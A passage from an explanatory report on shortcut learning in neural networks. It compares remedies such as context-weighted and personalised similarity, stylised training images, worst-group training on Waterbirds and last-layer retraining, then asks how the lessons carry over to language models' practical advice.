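AligNet gives each photograph one fixed embedding, so the similarity of two photographs doesn't depend on the purpose of the comparison. Born and colleagues' system lets similarity vary by turning a context photograph into a table of weights, which it uses to compare other photographs. The start of this report gave the umbrella the embedding (3, 4), the walking stick (5, 0) and the raincoat (0, 5). One context photograph might produce weights that count only shape, which would match the umbrella to the stick, and another might produce weights that count only rain, which would match it to the raincoat, without any change to the embeddings.

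The system learns the weights from people's choices, with penalties that keep the similarities close to the original ones. It matched those choices up to 15% more often than a system with a single fixed transformation. The improvement appeared in both the AligNet models and the original models, so context still helped after general training on human similarity. The contexts were only photographs. Participants were not given goals, such as packing for rain or getting a hat down from a shelf, and the researchers leave goals to future work.

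An average over many people can also misrepresent each of them. In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (October 2026), Chong, Chen and colleagues used data from eight people who had each arranged the same 100 pictures by similarity. They started with DreamSim, a model of average human judgments that describes a picture with 1,792 numbers. For each person, they learned how much weight to give each number. On pictures left out of the fitting, the model's correlation with that person's judgments rose from 0.245 to 0.314.

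They then used DreamSim to retrain models that predict a person's brain activity from the picture the person is looking at:

| Brain model | Correlation with the person's own judgments | Average change in accuracy of brain predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.192 | – |
| Trained on average judgments | 0.287 | −7.1% |
| Trained on personalised judgments | 0.377 | −9.2% |

The personalised models also reproduced some of the pattern of which people judged alike, which the models trained on average judgments did not. However, personalisation made the models less accurate at predicting brain activity, the task they were built for, and the loss of accuracy varied a lot between people. The model came to agree with the person on 6.2% of pairs of pictures on which they had disagreed, and to disagree on 3.5% of pairs on which they had agreed.

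The study had eight participants, so it can show that personal differences are learnable but not how large they usually are. A shop or a chatbot would also need to collect the judgments, and few customers will spend up to 45 minutes arranging pictures.

### Changing the data so that a shortcut fails

The other approach starts from a known shortcut. In the 2019 study that measured shape bias, Geirhos and others repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting to discourage networks from relying on texture. A cat might then have the brushstrokes of a seascape, so texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the ordinary photographs. It was worse at classifying ordinary photographs, but a network trained on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones did slightly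 better than the network trained only on ordinary ones.

The network trained only on repainted pictures was also more robust to noise and most other distortions, though not to blur. Mummadi and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, found that this robustness was not a benefit of using shape, as it had seemed. They made networks rely more on shape in several ways, and only the varied painting styles gave much protection, so a remedy can work for a different reason than its designers had in mind.

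Worst-group training changes the loss instead of the pictures. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which a rare group, such as the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds data, counts for little. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

loss = the largest of the four groups' average losses

In practice, their method gives each group a weight and raises the weight of groups with high losses at every step. Suppose that four groups start with equal weights, three have a loss of 0.1 and the fourth has a loss of 2. If the method multiplies each weight by e^loss and rescales them to add up to 1, the fourth group's weight rises from 25% to 69%. (The real steps are much smaller.)

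This does little if the network can memorise its training pictures, since every group's loss then falls to almost zero. The researchers therefore combined it with a strong penalty on large parameters:

| Training on Waterbirds | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Worst-group | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |

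The penalty made ordinary training much worse for the smallest groups, because the network could no longer memorise the exceptions and could rely only on the shortcut.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) describe a method that needs less computation. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then retrained only its last layer, which adds up the network's features to reach a decision. For the retraining, they used a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while overall accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

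The network had evidently learned to detect both the bird and the background, but gave the background too much weight. Reweighting existing features was also enough for a large gain when W was fitted to human choices. The bird result also qualifies the theory of gradient starvation, since the dominant background feature had not prevented the network from learning to detect the bird.

The two studies have different starting points, 60.0% and 74.9%, even though they use the same photographs and the same type of network. Training details alone can evidently make a difference of 15 points, so comparing remedies across papers is unreliable. The fall in overall accuracy is also a real disadvantage if the backgrounds will match the birds as often in use as they did in training.

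### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Worst-group training requires knowing the background of every training picture, and last-layer retraining requires knowing it for the balanced set, so someone must first suspect that the model relies on the background. Listing many suspected features doesn't solve the problem, because each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups. Ten such features and two labels make 2,048 groups, or about two pictures per group in Waterbirds.

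One way to find the groups is to look at a model's mistakes. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. On Waterbirds, many of those examples are birds on the unusual background, and the second network reached 86.7% accuracy in the worst group. The researchers still used group labels on a separate set of pictures to choose the settings. The method could also reduce accuracy on data with many wrong labels, since it would give the mislabeled examples extra weight too.

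*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets. The methods helped with some kinds of imbalance but not others. When no group labels were available, choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class (waterbirds, for example) worked surprisingly well.

The loss functions that Puli and colleagues proposed need no list of groups either, and UNMASK can find some shortcuts in text automatically.

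Training on human similarity judgments also works without a list of shortcuts, which is its main advantage. AligNet moved lizards away from plants although nobody had identified that error in advance. But this kind of training can only correct errors that conflict with how people generally compare things. It won't teach a hospital's model to ignore the lettering on an X-ray unless the people who supply the judgments ignore it too.

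### Language models' practical choices

Researchers have tried rebalancing on text, mostly with older models that choose from a fixed set of labels. Sagawa's team trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task where models can use words such as "never" as a shortcut to the answer "contradiction". Worst-group training raised accuracy in the worst group from 65.7% to 77.7%. Training document-search retrievers on harder examples is a similar remedy.

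Training data for practical advice is harder to rebalance. A developer can count how many sentences contain "never", but a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash doesn't include the fact that the car has to be there. The evidence from images doesn't transfer easily to practical advice either, because a model could learn that people group cars with lorries and still recommend walking to the car wash.

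Developers train chatbots on human judgments by asking people which of two answers is better. Those judgments can also contain shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava found that length and headings predicted which answers people had marked as better. A rater who doesn't think about the car might prefer a confident, well-formatted recommendation to walk.

Minimal pairs like those in CORE-100 could serve as balanced training data. If driving is right in one version of an errand and walking is right in the other, the distance, which is the same in both, predicts the answer only half the time, so the model can't lower its error by relying on it. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a language model this way and then measures its selectivity on unfamiliar kinds of errand. Such an experiment would need to exclude whole types of constraint from training, since a model trained on car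 washes and tyre shops may have learned only that errands involving cars require driving.
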